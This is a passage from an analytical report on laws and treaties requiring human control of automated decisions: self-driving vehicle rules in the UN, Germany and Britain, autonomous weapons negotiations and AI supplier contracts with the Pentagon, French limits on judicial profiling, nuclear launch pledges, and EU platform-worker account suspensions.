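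The British reading suited a government that was already preparing to allow such vehicles. It is also hard to reconcile with the other parties' decision to amend the treaty twice.

### Two amendments to the treaty

Belgium, Germany, France, Italy and Austria proposed the first amendment, according to *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch official treaty series. It took effect on 23 March 2016. Under the amendment, a system that influenced how a vehicle drives satisfied the duty of control if it met international vehicle regulations or if the driver could override it or switch it off.

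The car still needed a driver, but the first route tied the treaty to technical regulations, so the experts who wrote those regulations could now let drivers hand over more without another treaty amendment. Regulation 79 still had its speed limit, and a UN working group was already considering how to lift it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions (ACSF)*.

The second amendment added Article 34bis. Under the text in UNECE's *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2020), the requirement to have a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with rules on how the vehicle is built and with the country's own legislation on how it may operate. The amendment would pass unless a third of the parties objected within a year or called for a conference, and it took effect on 14 July 2022.

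Article 34bis is a deeming provision, like section 495A of the Australian Migration Act. The Australian section names the minister as the decision-maker, but Article 34bis does not say who the car's driver is, so each country must decide. A country's permission for driverless lorries also applies only on its own territory and does not oblige its neighbour to admit them. The convention on civil aviation similarly lets each state decide on pilotless flights over its territory.

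### Lane keeping at 130 km/h

Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, was the first UN regulation to let an approved system take over the driving. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h, which in practice restricted them to motorway traffic jams. The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h since January 2023.

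The permitted speed depends on how far ahead the car can reliably detect other road users. A system limited to 60 km/h must detect them at 46 metres, and one that drives at 130 km/h must do so at 150 metres. The regulation assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at *v* metres per second needs *v*²/10 metres to stop. At 130 km/h (36 metres per second), that is about 130 metres, which leaves 20 metres, or a little over half a second, for the system to react. The speed limit, like the autopilot's height limit, depends on a measured property of the particular machine.

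When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a warning that the person must take over. The warning must escalate within four seconds. If the person still does not respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It may not start this manoeuvre until ten seconds after the demand, unless there is a severe failure.

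Every such car must also carry a recorder, which logs:

- when the system was switched on or off, and how
- each transition demand and the reason for it
- emergency and minimum risk manoeuvres
- serious failures and detected collisions.

Each entry has a date, a time and the software version. The data must survive a crash test, and investigators must be able to read it through a standard port. The regulation allows a clock error of one second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres. Entries with the same timestamp must therefore show which came first, which matters if a demand and a collision are less than a second apart.

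The recorder can show whether the person or the system was driving, but not whether either drove well, because it does not store what the sensors detected. UN regulators agreed in 2022 that its main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, so settling liability was at most a secondary purpose.

### The 2026 rules for driverless vehicles

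On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted two regulations for vehicles that drive themselves with nobody ready to take over, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. A global technical regulation also covers countries outside that system, such as the United States and China, but each country must write it into its own law.

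According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, fit a recorder and report on the vehicles' performance once they are on the road. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so they could apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

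Manufacturers must now present a safety case instead of meeting a 10 km/h limit. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. In Kaplow's terms, regulators have replaced a rule with a standard, so a government engineer who could once check compliance by measuring a car's speed must now judge whether an argument is good. The FIA, the international motoring federation, supported the change but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating it as "the definitive validation of this technology".

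### Germany keeps the driver and adds a supervisor

Germany legislated before the UN did with both of its laws on self-driving cars. Its 2017 law allowed Level 3 cars, which drive themselves until they signal the person to take over. Its 2021 law allowed Level 4 cars, which need no driver within an operating area that the authorities have approved.

*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the Bundestag's research service, describes the older liability rules on which both laws build. A vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, pays for injury and damage that the vehicle causes, even if no one was at fault. The only general exception is force majeure, which does not normally include a software fault. The driver is also liable unless they can prove they took proper care. Victims can claim directly from the insurer.

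At Level 3, the person who switches the system on still counts as the driver, even while the car steers itself. The driver may look away from the traffic but must take over "without delay" when the system signals them to, or when it should be obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving.

At Level 4 there is no driver, so the 2021 law requires a responsible human, called the "technical supervisor", who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly, but the car must report its own faults. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse and stop somewhere safe.

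The Vienna Convention was one reason for this role. *German regulatory framework and provisions* (2024), an official presentation, links the duties of keepers, supervisors and manufacturers to compliance with the convention. Germany passed its law a year before Article 34bis took effect, when it still helped to be able to identify a responsible person. Gasparinetti argues that in 2017 and 2021 Germany used a gap in the international rules to advance the technology.

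### Britain releases the person in the driving seat

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* takes the opposite approach to the person at the wheel. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, that person is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence arising from how the vehicle drives. The user is still responsible for such things as fitness to drive, tolls and where the car is left. A user who deliberately tampers with the car to use the feature where it is not authorised loses the immunity.

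An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives, as Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. A licensed operator must also oversee any vehicle that can travel without a user-in-charge. The government may authorise vehicles only under safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

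The regulator can fine the company, and the company can lose its authorisation, but it is not prosecuted for careless driving in the user's place. It commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information. The Act therefore combines a rule about who is responsible with a disclosure rule that has criminal penalties. Its immunity provisions were not in force when it passed, and in 2025 the government was aiming to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

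### One crash under both laws

Suppose a commuter owns a Level 3 car, switches on lane keeping on a motorway and starts watching a film. The car brakes too late and hits a van that has broken down in the lane ahead, breaking the van driver's leg and the commuter's wrist. Assume the British Act is fully in force and covers the lane keeping feature.

The van driver is compensated in both countries without having to find the fault in the software. In Germany the commuter is strictly liable as the car's keeper, and the insurer pays. In Britain the insurer pays under a 2018 Act because the car caused the accident while driving itself.

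A commuter who breaks a wrist in a crash while the car is driving itself is better protected in Britain than in Germany. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers people inside the automated car as well as those outside it. German strict liability does not generally protect the driver, and German law counts the commuter as the driver even when the car is driving itself. The commuter would therefore need other insurance or a claim against the manufacturer.

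The commuter may also be to blame, depending on when the car signalled for help. The table is based on the assumption that the British authorisation gives users ten seconds to respond.

| Moment of the crash | Commuter's position in Germany | Commuter's position in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Before any transition demand | Not at fault, unless it was obvious that the system could not cope | Immune from prosecution for how the car drove |
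| Six seconds after the demand | At fault if a court finds the delay culpable | Still immune |
| Fourteen seconds after the demand | Very probably at fault | Immunity lost, unless the car broke the rules on what it must do when nobody takes over |

The German and British rules differ mainly in how they limit the user's reaction time. A paper published by the Bundestag defines "without delay" as without culpable hesitation, which has to be judged case by case. The commuter in the six-second case therefore learns only afterwards whether six seconds was too long. The British Act sets a fixed period instead, and a user who reacts within it knows they reacted in time. The drawback is that a user who sees the van two seconds into the countdown has little legal reason to brake before the tenth second.

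The recorder matters in both countries because the commuter largely bears the burden of proof. A German driver must rebut the presumption of fault. A British user must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. Without the recorder, both would have to rely on their own word in court.

The two countries also differ on who is responsible for the software. A German insurer that has paid the van driver can try to recover the money from the manufacturer through product liability, by proving a defect. A British insurer has a similar claim, but a regulator can also pursue the authorised company without waiting for anyone to sue. If the car had been a driverless taxi, the German keeper would still pay, while the technical supervisor would be liable only if someone proved negligence. In Britain, the licensed operator would be responsible as well as the authorised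 company.

### Erosion, or a ban exchanged for a test

Regulation 79's speed limit meets the first two tests for erosion because it was a written, dated rule and regulators now permit conduct that it forbade. The treaty is a weaker case because it required a human instead of forbidding a machine. On the third test, a conditional permission has replaced the speed limit, backed by national rules that assign responsibility.

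This change was more orderly than the one in European data protection law. Regulators allowed automated driving at 60 km/h on separated roads before allowing it at 130 km/h, and they required evidence at each step. But Germany passed its statutes before the international rules that were supposed to govern them, so the treaty partly followed a change that had already happened.

According to the Bundestag, Mercedes-Benz and BMW both obtained approval for Level 3 systems, then announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand. Lane keeping has therefore provided little evidence about whether legislators were right to permit it.

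The best evidence comes from driverless taxis in the United States, which never joined the 1968 convention. Waymo's researchers studied 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin by the end of January 2025. They used police-reported crashes to compare the cars with people driving similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries per mile, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

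The differences are large, and the comparison accounts for the most obvious objection, that taxis in sunny cities drive on easy roads. Waymo chose the method and employed the researchers, although the crash reports come from a federal database. A more basic problem is that the human group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. British law and the UN rules require the standard of a careful or competent driver, which is higher than the average driver's.

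Deaths are too rare for that mileage to show much about whether the cars prevent them. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be involved in about 0.7 deaths over 56.7 million miles. By the calculation used for automatic landings, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it beats the national rate. Waymo has driven much further since, but it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count as evidence after each major software update.

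One company's good record also does not carry over to another. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and the company later admitted that it had left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators, making the report false. The state could take the cars off the road at once because they needed its permission to be there, but that permission had depended partly on trusting Cruise to report what its cars did.

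## Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Car regulators could raise an existing speed limit, but no treaty has ever banned autonomous weapons, so there is no ban to weaken. Campaigners and many governments have asked for one since 2012. So far they have obtained a few agreed sentences about human responsibility, and the question is whether those sentences took the place of a ban during the negotiations.

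The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. The treaty has 128 parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

### The Pentagon's directive

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. The Pentagon adopted Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in the same week. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations, began in 2013.

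The current version of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in weapon systems*, dated January 2023, keeps the earlier wording that commanders and operators must be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive separates semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous ones, which select their own. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development starts and again before troops receive them. They must also pass realistic tests. Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised defences that protect ships and bases from fast attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

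The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons permits them under certain conditions. When the Pentagon revised the policy, an official pointed out that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). It also does not require a "human in the loop" for every attack, though some people say it does.

The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision had not made the phrase clearer. American diplomats have defended the vagueness. A ship's gun may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for an operator to approve each shot, while an officer planning an air strike may have days. Allies have chosen equally flexible words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply".

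### Eleven principles

Diplomats held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts that has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group decides by consensus, so in practice each state has a veto.

In 2019 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed on eleven guiding principles, none of which forbids a weapon. The best known is that people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for a responsible chain of human command. Others state that the law of war applies to these weapons and that the technology should not be described as if it were human.

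Governments that wanted stronger wording did not get it. Russia and the United States objected to naming human control as a critical issue for discussion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. The objection matters because a government can make a commander responsible for a weapon through wording alone, but to give the commander control, it must build, test and deploy the weapon so that the commander's choices determine what it attacks.

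The parties' review conference of December 2021 did not open treaty negotiations either. It told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and gave them ten days of meetings in 2022 (United Nations, 2022). Stop Killer Robots said the mandate fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed. In 2023 the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group's Dutch chair called this "a carefully crafted formula" in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording let states draft rules together while disagreeing about whether the rules would be legally binding.

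### Ban some weapons and regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty no longer want it to ban every autonomous weapon. They favour a two-tier approach, which the Secretary-General endorsed in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The treaty would ban weapons that work without human control or oversight and that nobody can use in line with the law of war, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

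The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed in 2021 that the regulations limit which targets a weapon may attack, for how long, over what area and on what scale. Such limits can reduce wrongful attacks even if the weapon itself stays the same. Suppose a commander sends a group of armed drones to hunt for military trucks over 40 square kilometres for six hours. They come across 2,000 civilian vehicles, and their software mistakes one in a thousand for a military truck, so the commander should expect two wrongful attacks. If a rule confined the same drones to two square kilometres and half an hour, with traffic equally dense, they would come across about eight civilian vehicles, and the expected number of wrongful attacks would fall to about one in every 120 missions. The commander could also check the smaller area beforehand for places such as a bus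 depot.

Banning weapons that nobody can use lawfully would change less than it seems to, because the law of war already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. A government that considers its drones lawful would also consider them outside the ban. Such a ban is a standard, not a bright-line rule, since someone has to judge each weapon against general principles. The Red Cross also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, which would be much closer to a bright line. An investigator could find a breach by establishing what kind of target the weapon looks for, although a government could change the target type with a software update.

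### The 2026 review conference

By the middle of the review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan have long been among them. The United States and Russia led the opposition, and India and Israel have also resisted a treaty. China has said it supports a ban, but its definition covers only weapons that nobody could switch off. The United States voted for General Assembly resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024 but against one in 2025.

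The experts adopted their final report on 4 September, according to the United Nations (2026). On the last day of the talks, the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation described in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report on the same investigation for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that they removed requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that users consider ethics. This happened in a closed meeting, after civil society observers had left. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

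In November the parties had to decide what the experts should do next. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate changed over the week:

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" and "instrument" as possible replacements for "negotiate" and "protocol" |
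| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the parties adopted a text without either phrase. The experts will keep drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether they should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Russia and the United States could not veto a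 treaty written there, but they probably would not join it either.

The record only partly supports the idea that language about who is responsible displaced the ban. In 2019 states adopted a sentence about accountability while two of them were resisting references to control. But nobody gave up a ban in exchange for that sentence, and supporters of a treaty also accept it and often use it in their arguments. It survived because every government could agree to it, while the consensus rule blocked nearly everything stronger. The cuts of November 2026 fit the idea even less, because the parties removed the reference to prohibitions without replacing it with a rule about responsibility.

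### Anthropic's two exclusions

A similar dispute arose in 2026 between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude certain uses, and the Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

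*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) explains why Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei, the company's chief executive, argues that the law has not caught up with surveillance by AI, since the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant.

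Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. Amodei wrote that today's frontier AI was not reliable enough for them, but accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and said that Anthropic had offered to help with research to make the systems more reliable. Anthropic was thus asking for an exclusion that might end when the technology improved, more like the autopilot's height limit than a permanent ban, though it gave no figure for the reliability required.

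Earlier on the day of Amodei's statement, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, had written on X that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If that was true, the exclusions would have barely restricted the Pentagon at the time. But it still had a principled reason to refuse them, because a supplier that can veto one use of a weapon or tool today may claim a veto over others later, perhaps in the middle of a war. Amodei denied wanting such a role and wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

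The Pentagon's deadline expired on 27 February. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief that the department had used two statutes, which led to two sets of proceedings:

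- On 26 March the federal court in San Francisco blocked the designation under the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, for the time being. Its order, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), also suspended Hegseth's ban on contractors.
- On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, while it considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported.
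- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the San Francisco court ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, according to Huamani (2026). Lin called the government's record "slim" and found the first designation unlawful.
- On 25 September the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the September ruling stood. The rulings concern different designations, so Anthropic has won one case and lost the other. Neither court had to decide whether the military may use AI to choose targets without a human.

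### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the day after Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the agreement included one of the company's main principles, "human responsibility for the use of force". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states the red line more strictly, as no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

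OpenAI's published contract clause follows neither version. It allows the system to be used for all lawful purposes but bars it from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore repeats, as a contractual promise, whatever restrictions already exist elsewhere. It doesn't use the phrase "human responsibility", and it isn't an attribution rule because it names nobody who must answer for an attack.

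Directive 3000.09, the most obvious source of such a restriction, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not use the words "human control", and it lets the Pentagon approve weapons that select their own targets. If the Pentagon approved such a weapon, the clause would probably not keep OpenAI's model out of it.

| Text | What it requires of people | What it rules out |
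|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate levels of judgment over force | No type of weapon |
| Terms that Amodei described | Nothing further | Claude in fully autonomous weapons, for now |
| Contract clause from OpenAI | Control, where another rule already requires it | Independently directing autonomous weapons in those cases |
| Senate committee bill of June 2026, as Liang describes it | Ultimate responsibility over force, with means to supervise and stop the weapon | No type of conventional weapon |

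OpenAI has safeguards beyond the clause. It supplies its models only through the cloud, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself. It also runs its own safety software and has staff with security clearances involved in the work. These obstacles may restrain the Pentagon more than any wording could. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone with a working radio link. OpenAI's control over its software also looks hard to reconcile with a later order. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends.

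The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", and that a later change would therefore not loosen its terms. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from Supreme Court precedent and the leading treatise on American contract law that OpenAI appears to be wrong. The published wording favours this conclusion, because it gives the directive's date only in a sentence about testing, while the restriction on autonomous weapons refers to law and policy in general.

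According to 谭, the government had not published a new directive by late September, although the 90 days had passed. The Pentagon is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by October 2027.

Congress may yet write responsibility into law. The Senate committee's bill would require that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Unlike OpenAI's clause, it would add duties that an inspector could check, such as recording how a system selected its targets, giving operators a way to stop it and keeping a register of failures. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang thought it uncertain whether the bill would pass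 the full Congress. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

### Who answers for an attack nobody foresaw

Opponents of a ban argue that the law of war already settles who is responsible. A state must answer for violations by its armed forces, whatever weapon they used. Commanders must take feasible precautions before an attack, and those who deliberately attack civilians commit a war crime. An autonomous weapon has no legal standing, so the person who launches it has launched the attack. On this view, a ban would not make anyone more accountable and could deprive soldiers and sailors of defences that react faster than people can.

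The argument is convincing about states but less so about individuals. A court can usually convict a commander of a war crime only if the commander acted with intent or knowledge. Commanders may also be liable for crimes they should have known their troops were committing, but this doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine can't commit one. Suppose the drones from the earlier example pass every test and then attack a school bus because of a flaw that no engineer predicted. The commander is formally responsible, but did not intend the attack and had no reason to expect it. The state may owe compensation, but a court would have no grounds to punish any individual.

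A defender of the existing law could reply that an accident with any weapon may leave no one criminally responsible. If a bomb's fin breaks and the bomb hits a house, lawyers do not usually complain of a gap in responsibility. But a faulty bomb normally lands near its target, whereas a weapon that selects its own targets can hit the wrong thing anywhere in the area it searches. A commander who launches one without knowing how it will behave may be reckless, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

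It can be hard to say who is responsible for an attack even when people approved it. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a returning British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had mistaken the jet for an enemy missile, and the battery's crew authorised the launch. A British inquiry found several causes, including the system's criteria for identifying missiles, the rules of engagement, the battery crew's training and a probable fault in the jet's identification equipment.

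Both sides therefore have reason to want predictable weapons. Predictability reduces the number of attacks nobody foresaw and makes it fair to blame a commander for the rest. It matters most under existing law, which relies on commanders to judge an attack before they launch it. Yet in September 2026 the United States and Russia, which oppose new binding rules, had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed from the experts' text.

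## Bans that have held and bans newly made

Most of the rules described so far attract attention because somebody changed them, so they cannot show how often bans on machine decisions give way. That also requires looking at bans that have lasted, such as aviation's two-pilot requirement and a 1978 French rule on court judgments. Several nuclear powers have also promised to keep people in control of launches. An EU rule on dismissing platform workers and some American state laws on insurance denials are too new to prove much. Utah, by contrast, has suspended part of its licensing law so that software can renew prescriptions.

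### French judges and personality profiles

Article 2 of the 1978 French law limited how courts, public bodies and companies could use machines to make decisions. Parliament has since relaxed the limits on public bodies and companies but kept the one on courts. The legislature, the technology and the original fears were the same for all three, so the difference probably comes from something particular to courts.

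The wording for courts did change. Under the 1978 text, a judgment that assessed a person's behaviour could not be based on automated processing that gave "a definition of the profile or personality" of that person. In 2004 Parliament changed this to processing "intended to evaluate certain aspects" of personality, wording close to that of the 1995 EU directive. The rule has been in Article 47 of the law since 2019. No version brought back the word "solely", so a judge still may not base a judgment even partly on a profile.

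The newer wording is broader in that it covers software that evaluates one aspect of a personality without defining the whole. It may also be narrower in that the ban's application depends on what the processing is for. Suppose a judge pastes a defendant's file into a general-purpose chatbot and asks how likely the defendant is to reoffend. The developer did not build the chatbot to evaluate personalities, but the judge is using it for that purpose, so the better reading is that the ban applies.

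The rule covers only judgments about behaviour. It did not stop the government from authorising DataJust in 2020 to estimate compensation for physical injuries from past appeal rulings. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, upheld the project in December 2021, but the justice ministry abandoned it within weeks. Speed cameras also fall outside the rule, because a fine rests on a measured speed and reaches a judge only if the driver contests it. France has therefore automated many minor punishments without changing the ban.

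In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial program's risk score at sentencing if the score did not determine the sentence and came with a written warning about its limits. Wisconsin thus relies partly on disclosure to regulate a practice that France forbids.

The French ban has probably held in large part because of the kind of act it governs. A judgment is a signed document with reasons, and the losing party can appeal. A judge who consults a profile and leaves it out of the reasons would be hard to catch, but cannot openly make a habit of it. Judges also have the standing to defend their own role. In 2019 Parliament made it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to reuse judges' names from published rulings to analyse or predict how they decide. A lack of incentive to automate does not explain much, since French courts are slow and a ministry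 could save money by automating them. Pressure on the ban may still grow, because the EU's AI Act allows software that helps judges research facts and apply the law, subject to conditions. This gives suppliers a lawful European market for tools that stop just short of profiling.

### Human control of nuclear launch

The Nuclear Posture Review, a policy document from October 2022, commits the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year, but Russia did not join them.

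China followed in part on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Biden was about to leave office, and it was unclear whether further talks would follow (VOV World, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, 2024).

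The Lima statement covers less than the American policy because it mentions only the decision. Suppose an AI system identifies a radar track as an incoming missile and recommends a response, and the president approves the response. The president has made the decision, so both governments could say they had kept their word. The American policy also covers the information that reaches the president, so it would require a person to check the warning. The difference matters because an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, and a president might have ten minutes or less to decide.

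The defence authorisation act that Biden signed in December 2024 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but it attaches no penalty. A stricter bill from 2023, which did not pass, would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The Senate committee's defence bill of June 2026 would turn the principle into a ban on AI deciding to launch. Until something like it passes, a new administration can replace the posture review with its own, but only Congress can repeal the policy statement in the act.

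In February 2023 the United States published a declaration on military AI for other governments to endorse, which included a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The version that governments endorsed that November left the promise out.

Nobody outside a nuclear command can check whether a country is keeping its promise of human control over nuclear weapons, because the software is secret. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the promise has not been tested in use. Its survival is therefore little evidence that it can be enforced, and better evidence that leaders have reasons to keep it. Only nine countries have the weapons, and in each of them the leaders who could abandon human control would be giving up their own power. They also have little to gain, because a country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack and does not need a machine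 that fires within minutes.

A government that fears losing its leaders and its arsenal in a first strike has less reason to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes how Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system to retaliate after such a strike, then left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider an automated system because faster missiles were shrinking the time a president would have to respond.

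### Suspending a courier's account

Food delivery and taxi platforms rely largely on software to allocate work, rate workers and block their accounts. The EU's Platform Work Directive of October 2024 (Directive 2024/2831) leaves most of this legal, but Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm.

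Like Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees, but it is stricter in several respects:

- It has no exceptions for contracts or consent.
- The reference to equivalent harm would cover a platform that keeps a courier's account open but stops sending orders.
- Reviewers must have the competence, training and authority to overrule the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

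A platform must also give the worker written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks. Data protection authorities enforce these rules and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Platform workers had already turned to Article 22 of the GDPR because platforms denied that they were employees with labour rights, as Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues describe in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). The article points out that workers cannot sign away Article 22's safeguards in a platform's terms of service. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the review little more than symbolic. Under the directive,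 workers need not argue that a decision was *solely* automated, but they and the platform can still dispute whether a person really took it.

The cost to platforms of reviewing suspensions looks modest. Suppose a platform has 100,000 couriers and its software flags 1% of them for suspension each month. At ten minutes per case, the reviews would take 167 hours a month, about one full-time job. At an hour per case, they would take about six full-time jobs. The harder fight in Brussels was over when platform workers count as employees, which could cost platforms far more. Germany abstained in the final vote of ministers.

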